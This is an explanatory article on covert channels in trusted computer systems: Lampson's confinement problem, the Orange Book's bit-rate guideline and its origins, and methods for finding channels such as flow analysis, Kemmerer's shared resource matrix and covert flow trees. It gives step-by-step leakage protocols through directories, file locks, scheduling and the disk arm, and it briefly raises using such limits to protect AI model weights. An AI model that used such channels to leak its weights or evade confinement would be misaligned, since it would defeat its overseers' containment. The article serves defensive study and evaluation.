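# Covert Channel Analysis and Bandwidth Thresholds in Trusted-System Evaluation

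## The confinement problem and what a covert channel is

A covert channel is a communication path that lets a process (a running program) transfer information in violation of the computer's security policy. It uses something that wasn't designed to carry messages, such as whether a table is full, whether a file is locked or how long a reply takes. One program deliberately changes this condition and another detects the change. By repeating this, the two can transfer a document or an encryption key that the policy forbids them to share.

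In 1983 covert channels became a concern for anyone who wanted to sell the US Department of Defense a highly secure computer. The department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book, required developers seeking one of the three highest ratings to search for these channels and determine how fast each could carry data. The book also included a guideline suggesting which rates were tolerable. A newer question is whether a limit in bits per second can also protect an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they contain far more data than the secrets the criteria protected. The answer depends partly on why engineers came to tolerate leaks.

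### Lampson's question

The confinement problem is ten years older than the criteria. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer can already keep the service from accessing other files. But a tax program, for example, has to see the customer's income, and the customer needs some assurance that it will not pass the figure to its author. Lampson observed that a service that does its job badly leaves wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. A solution had to work for any program, including one that tries to escape confinement.

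Lampson listed seven ways a service can leak a caller's data. A service with its own memory can keep the data and return it when its owner next calls. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the service finishes. It can also send a message to the owner's process, or encode data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Restricting the bill's format reduces that leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

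A file lock can also serve as a covert channel. Some systems prevent a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time, so a service that can only read a file can still send a bit by holding it open or leaving it closed. A program outside can detect which by trying to open the file for writing. Lampson gave a complete protocol using three such files: one for the data bit, one for the sender's signal that the bit is ready, and one for the receiver's acknowledgement. The sender sets the bit and raises its signal, the receiver reads the bit and acknowledges it, and both lower their signals before the next bit is sent.

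The subtlest leak on the list uses the load on the machine. The service varies its mix of computing and disk traffic, and a program running at the same time observes the resulting changes in system performance. Other users' work makes this signal noisy, but Lampson noted that information theory provides codes that can transmit the data reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

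To prevent these leaks, a confined program must keep no memory between calls. *Total isolation* also forbids it to call any other program. This is sufficient but quite impractical, because it rules out even innocent-looking requests to the supervisor (the core of the operating system), which can leak information. *Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requiring any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. The people who write the supervisor must then list every possible channel and block each one. Lampson doubted that there would be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

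Lampson sorted the channels into storage kept by the supervisor, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect on system load. The storage channels seemed manageable one at a time. For instance, the supervisor can deal with the file lock by letting the service keep reading a private copy when someone else tries to write the file. Lampson proposed *masking* for the bill and the system load, which means that the caller determines what goes into the channel. The caller computes the bill in advance from the vendor's published specifications, much as in an industrial purchase order, and the service may reject the job. *Enforcement* requires the supervisor to make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic.

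Lampson conceded that enforcement could take substantial resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could use fewer resources and instead "bound the capacity of the covert channels". Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with negligible error. The bit-rate limits of the 1980s are a version of this approach.

The meaning of "covert" has since broadened. As Millen pointed out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Lampson used the word only for a class of leaks that excluded storage, while later researchers apply it to both storage and timing channels. They classify the misuse of a legitimate channel as information hiding, in which two parties who are allowed to communicate hide extra information in their messages.

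### Multilevel systems and Trojan horses

The military had a similar problem with multilevel systems, which are computers that hold data of several classifications and serve users with different clearances at once. Files carry labels such as Secret or Unclassified, and each process runs at a level no higher than its user's clearance. A process may not read data above its own level. It also may not write data to a lower level, a rule called the *-property ("star property"). The policy is mandatory, meaning that ordinary users cannot waive it, even for files they created.

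Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, explained on the website Multicians that the ban on writing down mainly protects honest users from Trojan horses, which are programs that do their stated job while secretly serving someone else. The ban can't stop a disloyal user from memorising a secret and typing it into an unclassified file. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere 1984), a bulletin for the Multics developers, described the likely course of a Trojan horse attack. Most programs, even on secure systems, probably come from people with comparatively low clearances. A user with a high clearance runs one of these programs, and it also reads every classified file open to that user. The *-property stops it from copying those files to a place where its author could read them, so it signals their contents through a covert channel to a second program, which the author runs at a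 low level. By convention, the process that holds the secret is called High and the process that may not learn it is called Low.

Covert channels can arise without a fault in the usual sense. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the hardware and software that enforce the security policy and must be correct for it to hold. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, described a covert channel as typically a side effect of properly functioning TCB software. Millen learned this early on, at a meeting about an experimental security kernel at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the standard model of the reading and writing rules. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota.

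Covert channels matter only under a mandatory policy, as Gligor (1993) explained in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the National Computer Security Center. Under a discretionary policy, where users decide who may read their files, a Trojan horse acts with its victim's permissions and can pass on the data through ordinary files or messages, so it does not need a slow and awkward covert channel. Proctor and Neumann similarly concluded that installations where every user has clearance for all the data can tolerate covert channels, because the channels give a malicious user nothing new.

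Gligor therefore defined covert channels in terms of the policy. A possible communication between two processes is covert if and only if the policy model forbids communication between the subjects those processes represent. The same mechanism can be a covert channel on one system and permitted on another. A signal from Low to High is harmless under a multilevel secrecy policy, which lets information flow upward, but violates a policy that separates the two completely. Covert channels can also be used to corrupt data. In Gligor's example, a low-integrity user covertly feeds instructions to a Trojan horse inside an accounts-payable program, which then prints cheques it should not.

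### Lipner's reply

Steven Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, presented in 1975, applied the military rules to Lampson's borrowed program. If every place where a program can leave data carries a label, and the operating system rejects writes to lower labels, the program has nowhere to leave its message. Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarize Lipner as arguing that identifying all those places is difficult but possible.

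Lipner had named the "high water mark" rule as an alternative to the *-property. The rule gives each new object the classification of the most secret object its creator has read. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) showed that this rule can itself open a channel if a low process can detect that an object exists without being able to read it. The confined program can then send a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects, which the low process counts. The *-property appeared to avoid this problem by prohibiting detectable creation.

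To prevent leaks through the perception of time, Lipner suggested giving each process only a virtual time, a clock that depends on that process's own activity and so reveals nothing about the activity of others. Lipner was unsure that this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Gligor later objected that many system functions depend on a real, continuous clock, and that cooperating processes can construct their own time reference, for instance by incrementing a counter in a file or a memory segment. Lipner concluded that access rules could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels, in Lampson's narrow sense, seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty and might be impossible wherever processes share physical resources.

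### Two channels step by step

In a *storage channel*, one process changes a stored value or state and another process reads the effect. Gligor's example comes from systems with a UNIX-like interface, where a user can create an "upgraded" directory: a directory at High's level inside a parent directory at Low's level. Only a process at the parent's level may remove it, so Low may remove it but High may not. By UNIX convention, nobody can remove a directory that isn't empty. High sends data to Low as follows.

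1. Low creates the upgraded directory.
2. To send a 1, High creates a file in it. To send a 0, High leaves it empty.
3. Low asks the system to remove the directory.
4. An error tells Low that the bit was 1, and success that it was 0. The two restore the starting position and go on to the next bit.

The error code carries the information from High to Low, even though Low never reads a High file and High never writes to a Low one. Multics did not have this channel because it let users remove a directory together with everything under it. Changing UNIX to match would break programs that rely on the existing convention, which Gligor considered undesirable.

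In a *timing channel*, one process changes how long something takes and another measures the time. A shared processor is enough to create one. The operating system hands out processor time in slices, or quanta, typically of 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. High can use a short part of its quantum to send a 0 or a longer part to send a 1, then sleep until its next turn. Low reads the bit by measuring how long it waited for the processor. Alternatively, the two can agree in advance on a series of moments, one for each bit. High runs at a given moment to send a 1 and blocks itself to send a 0. Low can tell the difference because two processes cannot run on one processor at once.

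Gligor put the maximum rate of these processor-scheduling channels at 5 to 300 bits per second on machines comparable to the fast workstations of 1993, depending on the operating system and its scheduling parameters. Those figures assume that High and Low have the machine to themselves. In normal use, High and Low have little control over the schedule and background processes disturb the signal, so Gligor thought these channels were much harder to exploit than the upgraded directory.

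### Noise and synchronisation

The upgraded directory is a noiseless channel. Low receives every bit correctly with probability 1 because no other user can access a directory private to the pair. The scheduling channel is noisy because any third process that runs on the processor can corrupt a bit. The sender and receiver can correct these errors with error-correcting codes, whose redundant bits lower the useful rate.

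Noise offers less protection than one might expect. Van Vleck recalled telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two Multics processes running on a large working installation under average load. Text typed into one came out of the other some seconds later, at teletype speed, with an occasional X where the simple code had lost synchronization. The sender signalled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file, and the receiver timed its own reads to see whether those pages were already in memory. Proctor and Neumann considered a much slower channel, which delivers one bit every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of its bits wrong. A spy using it to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question receives a first, doubtful reply in about seventeen minutes and reaches 99 per cent confidence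 in around five hours.

Sender and receiver must also stay synchronized, or Low will read the same bit twice or miss one. This generally takes a signal in each direction, one for "bit ready" and one for "bit read", and Lampson's protocol uses its two extra files for these signals. A multilevel policy makes synchronization easier because it allows information to flow from Low to High. Low can therefore acknowledge each bit with an ordinary message, and of the two signals, only "bit ready" must be covert. The pair can also encode that signal in the data, which slows the channel, or replace it with a clock that both can see.

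That last substitution turns a storage channel into a timing channel, which is one reason Gligor saw no fundamental difference between the two and kept the distinction only for consistency with the Orange Book. The standard hard case is the disk arm. To save movement, many disk controllers sweep the arm in one direction, serving requests in order of position, and then sweep back. Low requests cylinder 55 (the ring of data at one position of the arm) and waits until the arm is there. High then requests cylinder 53 to send a 0, or 57 to send a 1. Low then requests both 52 and 58. The arm continues in the direction High sent it, so Low receives 52 first if High sent a 0 and 58 first if High sent a 1.

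The bit is stored in the position and direction of the disk arm, as in a storage channel, and Low can read it from the order of two replies without a clock. But Low could also learn the bit by timing the two requests, according to UC Davis' course notes, *Covert Channels*. Gligor listed the example among timing channels. Karger, Mason and colleagues treated it as a storage channel in *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, a patent from the computer maker Digital Equipment. John Wray, one of the patent's inventors, questioned the division itself in a separate paper, arguing that some channels have aspects of both (Wray, 1992).

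Labeling a channel as storage or timing still has practical consequences. Gligor reported that no accepted method existed for finding all timing channels, and that they are much harder to audit because they exploit normal system activity. At class B2, the lowest Orange Book class that requires any covert channel analysis, developers must search only for storage channels. They therefore have to look for the disk-arm channel only if it is labeled a storage channel.

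## What the Orange Book required and where its bit rates came from

For most of the 1970s, the Defense Department paid research contractors to develop secure computers. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how, late in that decade, the department decided to define criteria for commercial manufacturers to meet and to evaluate their products against them. The Orange Book grew out of that decision. In 1981 the department created a Computer Security Center within the National Security Agency to run the evaluations. Schaefer, one of the book's architects, recalled in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that drafts had powder blue, white and "sickly" olive green covers before the orange one of 15 August 1983.

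The criteria sort systems into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A, and split some divisions into numbered classes. The book covers covert channels in two places, which readers often confuse. Part I contains the requirements a system must meet to earn a rating, none of which includes a bit rate. The rates are all in Part II, among the rationale and advice, in a one-page section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. According to Millen, there were "never any requirements, just guidelines" on how fast a channel could be, and the guidelines kept growing and changing.

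### The requirements for B2, B3 and A1

The 1985 edition of the Orange Book requires a B2 developer to "conduct a thorough search for covert storage channels" and to determine the maximum bandwidth of each one, by measurement or engineering estimation. The system must also be able to audit (record in a protected log) the events that a program could use to exploit these channels.

The developer's design documentation must also present the results of the analysis and the trade-offs involved in restricting the channels. It must identify the auditable events and give the bandwidth of every known storage channel whose use the audit mechanism can't detect. If the developer has slowed any channels down, the test documentation must include results showing how well the method works. The requirement to report undetectable channels implies that a developer can leave them in a B2 system, provided that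 the documentation discloses their bandwidth.

The B3 search requirement omits the word "storage", so the developer must also look for timing channels and determine their rates. Gligor took this to mean that the developer must describe how a program could use each timing channel and list every independent source of timing, such as a processor or an input/output processor. The audit requirement still covers only storage channels.

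B3 also adds a requirement that the system monitor the build-up of auditable events that may indicate an imminent security violation, and notify the security administrator immediately when they exceed a threshold. If the events continue, the system must take the least disruptive action that will stop them. These thresholds apply to logged events and are unrelated to the guideline's bit rates.

An A1 system has the same features as a B3 system, but its developer must provide stronger evidence that they work. As part of that evidence, the developer must analyze covert channels using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques applied to a precise specification of the system. The developer may still use informal techniques to identify timing channels. Gligor advised A1 developers to examine the source code as well, because they may otherwise miss some channels.

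The introduction to class A1 also states that the continued existence of any identified channel "must be justified". This is the closest the requirements come to a rule about which channels are acceptable, and it doesn't define what counts as a justification. At B2, a developer who found a storage channel of 500 bits per second could satisfy the literal wording by measuring it, documenting it and making its use auditable. But the requirement at each class ends by referring the reader to the guideline, which probably helped to make the distinction between requirement and guideline less clear.

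### The reasons for 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second

Slow covert channels are less of a threat than fast ones, but slowing a channel below a certain rate often slows the computer for its legitimate users too. The guideline starts from this trade-off and is meant to give developers an idea of how fast is too fast.

The Orange Book called any rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Its reasoning was that it didn't seem appropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced output. According to Millen, the device in mind was the ASR-33 teletype. By December 1984, Loepere was already describing 100 bits per second as "old teletype speed". Terminal speed also has little to do with how much harm a leak would cause, and if it really determined the limit, faster terminals would justify faster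 leaks.

Every multilevel system has some fairly slow covert channels that are deeply ingrained in its design, and reducing them could be very expensive. For this reason, the Orange Book says that channels with a maximum rate below 1 bit per second are "felt" to be acceptable in most application environments, but it gives no calculation to support that figure.

The Orange Book also accepted that some systems could not eliminate every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. But it said that a system could audit the use of these channels without slowing down, so administrators could detect a significant leak and deal with it through their own procedures. It therefore recommended that a system be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds (0.1 bits per second). This explains why auditing is useful, but not why it should start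 at a tenth of the rate the book had just called acceptable.

At eight bits per character, 100 bits per second is about 12 characters a second. A channel of 1 bit per second can carry 10,800 characters in a day, or several pages of text, and a channel of 0.1 bits per second can carry 1,080, or a long paragraph. The guideline doesn't include this conversion, and none of its reasons refer to the size of the secret or how long it must stay secret.

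The Defense Department revised many passages of the Orange Book when it adopted the book as a standard in 1985. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions, lists no change to the covert channel guideline.

### The policy with two limits

Gligor's 1993 guide turned this advice into a policy for handling channels, with a suggested lower limit *b* of 0.1 bits per second and a suggested upper limit *B* of 1 bit per second. The guide keeps the old figure of 100 bits per second only as background.

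| Maximum rate of the channel | Storage channel | Timing channel |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Ignore | Ignore |
| From 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Audit; if this is impossible, document the rate | No action specified |
| Above 1 bit per second | Eliminate, or reduce to 1 bit per second, wherever possible; audit what remains, or document the rate if this is impossible | Eliminate, or reduce to 1 bit per second, wherever possible |

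Gligor also summarized the Orange Book's advice more briefly, and this version is stricter in one respect. It recommends eliminating channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible, and reducing to 1 bit per second only those that the developer can't eliminate.

Gligor pointed out that the words "wherever possible" allow a system to earn a high rating while still having channels faster than 1 bit per second. Millen noted that some hardware channels, such as those that arise when processors compete for a shared bus (the path that carries data between components), run at thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. A firm limit of 1 bit per second would have been unrealistic because it could have ruled out any computer with such a bus.

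The policy also allows storage channels that the system can't audit, and it is even more lenient with timing channels. The guideline recommended being able to audit any kind of channel above 0.1 bits per second. Gligor's policy applies this recommendation only to storage channels, in line with the audit requirement in Part I, because auditing some timing channels is impractical. A timing channel that the developer can't slow down may therefore remain at full speed with no record of its use. Even for storage channels, the Orange Book requires only that the system be able to audit them, not that anyone turn the auditing on.

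Both limits also apply to each channel separately. Ten storage channels of 0.09 bits per second would each fall below *b*, but a Trojan horse that could use them all at once could leak 0.9 bits per second. Gligor recommended accounting for such combinations when estimating bandwidth, but acknowledged that the Orange Book did not call for it.

Developers could read the same guideline quite differently. Nine years before Gligor's guide, Loepere had set out rules for Multics with four bands, and presented them as what B2 required:

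- Above 100 bits per second, the developers had to remove the channel or slow it down enough to put it in a lower band.
- From 10 to 100, they could instead have the system detect and audit attempts to use it.
- From 1 to 10, they could also simply document the channel in the security administrator's manual.
- Below 1, they could ignore it.

The boundary at 10 bits per second does not appear in the guideline. Under Loepere's rules, a channel of 50 bits per second could keep its full speed if the system audited it, whereas under Gligor's policy the developer should reduce it to 1 bit per second if possible. The Multics developers could ignore a storage channel of half a bit per second, but Gligor would have had them audit it. Above 100 bits per second, Loepere's rules were stricter because they made no exception for channels that were too hard to slow.

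Neither version was binding. Gligor's guide states that the Orange Book is the only measure of compliance. It also warns that its bandwidth policy may be out of date and tells readers to ask the Center for the current policy.

### Developer, evaluator and accreditor

The developer, usually a computer manufacturer, searched for the channels, determined their rates and decided how to handle them. Gligor wanted independent evaluators who applied the same method to the same manuals, specifications and code to find the same channels. The developer could leave out channels that only administrators or operators could exploit through trusted software. Gligor considered these irrelevant because such people already have more effective ways to disclose secrets.

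The Center's evaluators first held informal discussions with the manufacturer about the product and the rating it might receive. In the formal evaluation, a team examined the product against the criteria and ran its own security tests. For division B, which includes B2 and B3, the Orange Book's testing guidelines called for a team of at least three people with computer science degrees or the equivalent. The team had to devise at least fifteen tests and spend at least two months on testing. For division A, the minimum was twenty-five tests and three months. These tests covered the system's security as a whole, not just its covert channels.

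At the end of an evaluation, the Center added the product and its rating to the Evaluated Products List. Under the 1985 edition, the team also wrote a public report comparing the product with the criteria. The Center told the manufacturer about vulnerabilities as the team found them, so the manufacturer could fix them before the evaluation ended. Outside the company, only US government staff who needed to know could see the details of the vulnerabilities.

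A rating did not give anyone permission to put classified data on the machine. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983) distinguished evaluating a product from two later steps that concern a particular installation. In certification, specialists assess whether the whole system, including its physical security and procedures, meets the security requirements for its intended use. In accreditation, the designated approving authority formally approves the system for operation. The 1985 edition added that these officials are "ultimately responsible for specifying security of systems they accredit".

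This division of work makes a universal bit-rate limit hard to justify. The danger from a covert channel depends on what data the system holds, who uses it and how easily they can exploit the channel in that setting, but the evaluators deliberately judged a product without considering its applications or surroundings. Gligor suggested, for example, that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a B2 system that holds only Secret and Top Secret data and can't leak anything below Secret. The same rates might be unacceptable on an A1 system with a wider range of classifications.

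Gligor admitted that no specific policy justified the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. They rested on the judgment that 1 bit per second was acceptable in most environments, given how much performance would suffer at lower rates, and on the old comparison with terminals. Gligor thought the guideline's intent was sound but that its numbers "may be less than satisfactory". The guide treats both limits as outside the scope of the Orange Book and recommends that accreditors set them for the threats at each site. Its examples range from 10,000 bits per second for a large collection of satellite images to 0.002 for short-lived encryption keys.

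By the time an accreditor could choose a limit, however, the manufacturer had designed the product and the Center had rated it. Gligor therefore recommended that, where practical, systems include delays that a site's security administrators could adjust. Developers were also to document how configuration changes affected their bandwidth measurements, so that accreditors could estimate how fast the channels would be on their own machines.

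## Finding channels in specifications and source code

Developers must find a covert channel before they can measure it, slow it down or audit it. The Orange Book required a "thorough search" at class B2 but prescribed no method. Gligor ruled out only ad hoc, undocumented methods that evaluators could not repeat on test cases they chose.

Gligor described the target of the search as a triple: a variable inside the TCB, the operations High can use to alter the variable, and the operations Low can use to view it. An operation is any request a program can make to the TCB, such as creating a file. In the upgraded-directory channel, the variable is whether the directory is empty. High alters it by creating or deleting a file, and Low views it by trying to remove the directory.

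For each variable, the developer needs to list every operation that can alter or view it, because the fastest operations determine the channel's maximum rate. The list also shows where in the TCB to put delays or audit code. On UNIX systems, most of the variables involved in covert channels had between about ten and forty such operations.

Some variables that can carry a covert channel are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as places to store data. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gives the examples of file locks and device-busy flags. A file has a security label and the TCB checks every attempt to read it, but a lock on the file usually has no label of its own.

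Developers could look for these variables in the reference manuals, the top-level specification (a precise description of what each operation does) and the source code. Every finished system has manuals, but they contain little about how the TCB works internally, and by the time they exist it may be too late to change an operation that causes a channel. A specification is written early enough for developers to change the design. Only the source code can reveal potentially all the storage channels in the software, but in 1993 analyzing it took a lot of skilled labor and there were few tools.

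### Syntactic flow analysis

One way to search a specification or program is to work out where each statement sends information. The assignment `a := b` sends information from *b* to *a*, unless *b* is a constant. A conditional statement can also send information from a variable that it never copies:

`if v = k then w := b else w := c`

Suppose a program copies either *b* or *c* into *w*, depending on whether *v* equals *k*. Anyone who sees *w*, and knows that *b* and *c* differ, can tell whether *v* was equal to *k*. Information has therefore flowed to *w* from *v*, as well as from whichever of *b* and *c* the program copied.

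The analyst then applies a flow policy, which under the multilevel rules is that information may flow from *x* to *y* only if the level of *y* is at least as high as the level of *x*. This turns each statement into a *flow formula*. The formula for the assignment is

level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*)

and the conditional requires level(*w*) to be at least as high as the levels of *v*, *b* and *c*. A tool combines the formulas for all the statements in an operation and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. If the prover can't prove a formula, the flow may be illegal and an analyst has to examine it.

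In the guide for the National Computer Security Center, Gligor wrote that this method is fairly easy to automate, can handle one operation at a time, and finds every flow in the analyzed text that leads to a covert channel. But it needs source code or a formal specification, since a tool can't derive flow formulas from ordinary English.

The main weakness of syntactic information-flow analysis is false alarms. The method assumes that every variable has a security level, but many variables inside the TCB serve processes at all levels, so their levels change from one call to the next. Gligor's example comes from Secure Xenix, IBM's secure version of the UNIX-like system Xenix. In the operation that gives a process access to a message queue, information flows through a variable called "mode". The flow formula is unprovable because the levels of its variables depend on which process is calling.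 Yet the flow is legal, because the program reaches those statements only after security checks that block every illegal use of the variable. The analysis does not take these checks into account. It is called syntactic because it looks at the form of the statements and ignores the conditions under which they run.

False alarms were common. When analysts applied a flow tool to the specification of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, they were left with 68 formulas they couldn't prove. Only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels, and the rest were false alarms. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program in the specification language Ina Jo, and all but one were false.

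Someone had to examine each of these by hand. The SCOMP analysts traced unprovable formulas back to lines of the specification, and from there to lines of code. Gligor noted that locating an illegal flow in a large program could be very difficult, and that the Gypsy flow analyzer, one of the leading tools, provided little help.

### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method avoids the main source of these false alarms because it doesn't assign levels to internal variables. The analyst lists every attribute of every resource that processes share, such as a file's size or whether it is locked. These attributes form the rows of a matrix, and the operations form the columns. A cell contains an R if the operation references (reads) the attribute and an M if it modifies the attribute.

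Kemmerer demonstrated the method on a small system in which several processes may have a file open for reading, or one process may lock it for writing. Three of its eight operations are enough to show how the matrix works:

- **Lock File** locks a file if the caller has permission to write it, nobody has locked it and nobody has it open.
- **Open File** opens a file if the caller has permission to read it and nobody has locked it. The system adds the caller to the file's "in-use set", the list of processes that have it open.
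- **File Locked** tells a caller with permission to write the file whether it is locked.

The analyst fills in the matrix by reading the description of each operation. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate a reference, and words such as "set" and "replace" indicate a modification.

| Attribute of the file | Lock File | Open File | File Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
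| Locked (yes or no) | R, M | R | R |
| Locked by (which process) | M | | |
| In-use set | R | R, M | (R) |

The R in parentheses comes from the next step, the *transitive closure*, which adds indirect references to those taken from the descriptions. File Locked reads only the "locked" attribute, but Lock File reads the in-use set to decide whether to set that attribute. The answer from File Locked can therefore depend on the in-use set, so the analyst adds an R to that cell. In general, if an operation reads an attribute that a second operation modifies, the first operation inherits all the second one's references. The analyst repeats this step until there are no more references to add.

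A row can reveal a storage channel only if it contains both an R and an M, because one process must be able to change the attribute and another must be able to detect the change. In this small matrix, the "locked by" row has no R, so the analyst can discard it. The analyst then gives each remaining reference one of four labels:

- **L** means that the two processes already have a legal way to communicate. For example, Open File reads the "locked" attribute. But a process that locks a file can write to it and a process that opens it can read it, so they can simply use the file.
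- **N** means that the receiver learns nothing useful. When Open File adds the caller to the in-use set, the caller finds out nothing about the other members.
- **S** means that the sender and receiver are the same process. In the full example, a process that succeeds in writing to a file learns that the file is locked, but it must have locked the file itself.
- **P** means that there is a potential covert channel.

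Kemmerer marked Lock File's reference to the in-use set as a potential channel (P). Under the multilevel rules, High may read a Low file and Low may write to it. High opens the file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0. Low tries to lock the file, then calls File Locked to see whether it succeeded. If it did, the bit was 0. Lampson had described much the same channel ten years earlier, but an analyst could now find it by following a procedure. In the full example, five attributes had both an R and an M, and two of them, "locked" and the in-use set, were potential channels.

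Developers can apply the matrix to an English description, a formal specification, source code or hardware, and can update it as the design changes. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) tried it on the high-level design of a real system, Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. They compared it with noninterference, in which analysts try to prove that nothing High does changes anything Low can observe. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 21* (2026), the analysts built the matrix by hand and found two covert channels, one through an object's security level and the other through its type.

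Doing without security levels also has disadvantages. An analyst can't prove an operation secure on its own, because a channel depends on what other operations do to the same attribute. This makes it harder to check operations that developers add later. The matrix can also produce potential channels that flow analysis would eliminate automatically. One tool could generate the matrix from an Ina Jo specification, but in 1993 no tool could build it from TCB source code, and building it from source code was by far the most time-consuming part of the work.

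The accuracy of the matrix also depends on the description used to build it. Gligor tested this by building one from the Xenix reference manuals for three file-system variables and comparing it with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The manual-based matrix omitted about half the relevant operations for one variable, "mode", and a third for another, "file_table". Even for the operations it included, more than half the R and M entries came from the code analysis. Three variables are a small sample, and different manuals might have given better results, but the comparison suggests that a search without source code could miss a large share of the ways to use a channel. The Orange Book did not require B2 developers to search their source code, but Gligor recommended that they search it as well.

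### Covert flow trees

The matrix shows which attributes could carry information, but the analyst still has to work out the sequence of operations High and Low would use. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a systematic way to search for these sequences. The analyst starts with the goal of communicating through a particular attribute and breaks it into smaller goals until each branch ends in an operation or a dead end.

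The UC Davis lecture includes a tree for the "locked" attribute of a file, in a system much like Kemmerer's. It has two further operations. Unlock File removes the lock, and File Opened tells a process with permission to read the file whether anyone has it open. The analyst first lists the attributes that each operation references, modifies and returns to its caller. The third list is needed because a process can detect a change directly only if an operation returns the attribute. In outline, the tree is:

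- **Goal: communicate through "locked"** (requires both of the following)
  - **Modify "locked"** (either operation will do)
    - Lock File
    - Unlock File
  - **Recognize the change** (either route will do)
    - *Directly:* File Locked
    - *By inference from the in-use set* (requires both of the following)
      - Open File
      - **Recognize a change in the in-use set** (either route would do)
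        - *Directly:* File Opened
        - *By inference:* dead end

The indirect route works because Open File adds a process to the in-use set only if the file is unlocked. The lock's state therefore affects the in-use set, which the receiver can read instead of the lock.

To get the operation sequences, the analyst combines each way of modifying the attribute with each way of recognizing the change. This tree gives four:

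1. Lock File, then File Locked.
2. Unlock File, then File Locked.
3. Lock File, then Open File, then File Opened.
4. Unlock File, then Open File, then File Opened.

The first two form a direct channel, in which High locks or unlocks the file and Low checks whether it is locked. The other two form an indirect channel. High locks the file to send a 0 and unlocks it to send a 1. Low tries to open the file and then calls File Opened to see whether the attempt succeeded. Removing File Locked would close the direct channel but not the indirect one.

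Some trees contain loops, because one attribute can affect a second that in turn affects the first. The analyst therefore limits how many times a path may repeat a loop, and any sequence that needs more repetitions won't appear in the results. The tree also doesn't show whether a sequence breaks the security policy, so the analyst has to check each one against the access rules.

### Searching the source code

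*On the identification of covert storage channels in secure systems* (Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran, 1990) presents a method for finding these channels in source code and applies it to the Secure Xenix kernel, the core of the operating system. The method combines flow analysis with a comparison of operations and variables much like Kemmerer's.

The analyst first selects the kernel functions that ordinary users, not just administrators, can reach, then finds every kernel variable that a user's process can alter or view. Altering a variable counts only if the process has some control over the change. An operation that always sets the variable to the same value doesn't count, for example, because the process can't use it to choose between a 0 and a 1. Viewing a variable counts only if the process can distinguish at least two of its states.

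A process can also view a variable indirectly. Suppose an operation sets *z* to 1 if *y* is 0, sets *z* to 0 otherwise, and then returns *z*. The caller never receives *y* but can tell whether it was 0. The analyst uses flow analysis to find these cases. The analyst also has to identify aliases, which are different names in the program for the same piece of memory.

The last step is to match the operations that alter each variable with those that view it, and apply the system's access rules to each pair. Syntactic flow analysis applies a policy to internal variables from the start. Tsai and colleagues instead applied it only once they could determine a variable's level from the files or other labeled objects involved in the flow, which avoided the false alarms that come from guessing the level.

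Gligor reported that applying the method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) described a three-part system that automated most of this work. The first part translates each statement of the C source code into a list of flows. The second combines these into flows that run from one operation to another through a shared variable, and records the conditions under which each can occur. The third compares the combined flows with the access rules implemented in the TCB's code and keeps those that violate the rules. To analyze a TCB written in another language, a developer would have to replace only the first part.

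He and Gligor reported that this tool found all the potential storage channels in the Secure Xenix source code without raising false alarms about illegal flows. That result is much better than the one for SCOMP, but it comes from the tool's own developers and covers only one operating system. A program also might not be able to use every channel the tool found.

### Potential and real channels

These methods examine a description of the system without running it, so they produce a list of potential channels. A potential channel is real only if two processes can carry out a sequence of steps that sends information through it.

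Some potential channels aren't real because the conditions for the flow never arise. In UNIX, the operations for reading and writing a file call the same internal function, which behaves differently depending on whether its "mode" is set to read or write. An analysis of that function finds the flows for both modes. But the read operation can never set the mode to write, so a process can't use a read to trigger the flows that require write mode.

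Another reason is that an operation may change the variable in a way that High can't use to signal. Secure Xenix has a table of open files that all processes share. High can signal by filling the last free entry, and Low can detect this by trying to open a file. The "fork" operation, which creates a new process, also changes this table by increasing the count of processes using each open file. But it doesn't take up a new entry, so High can't use it to fill the table. Gligor pointed out that this potential channel would disappear if the analyst treated the count as a separate variable. The number of potential channels therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the system's data.

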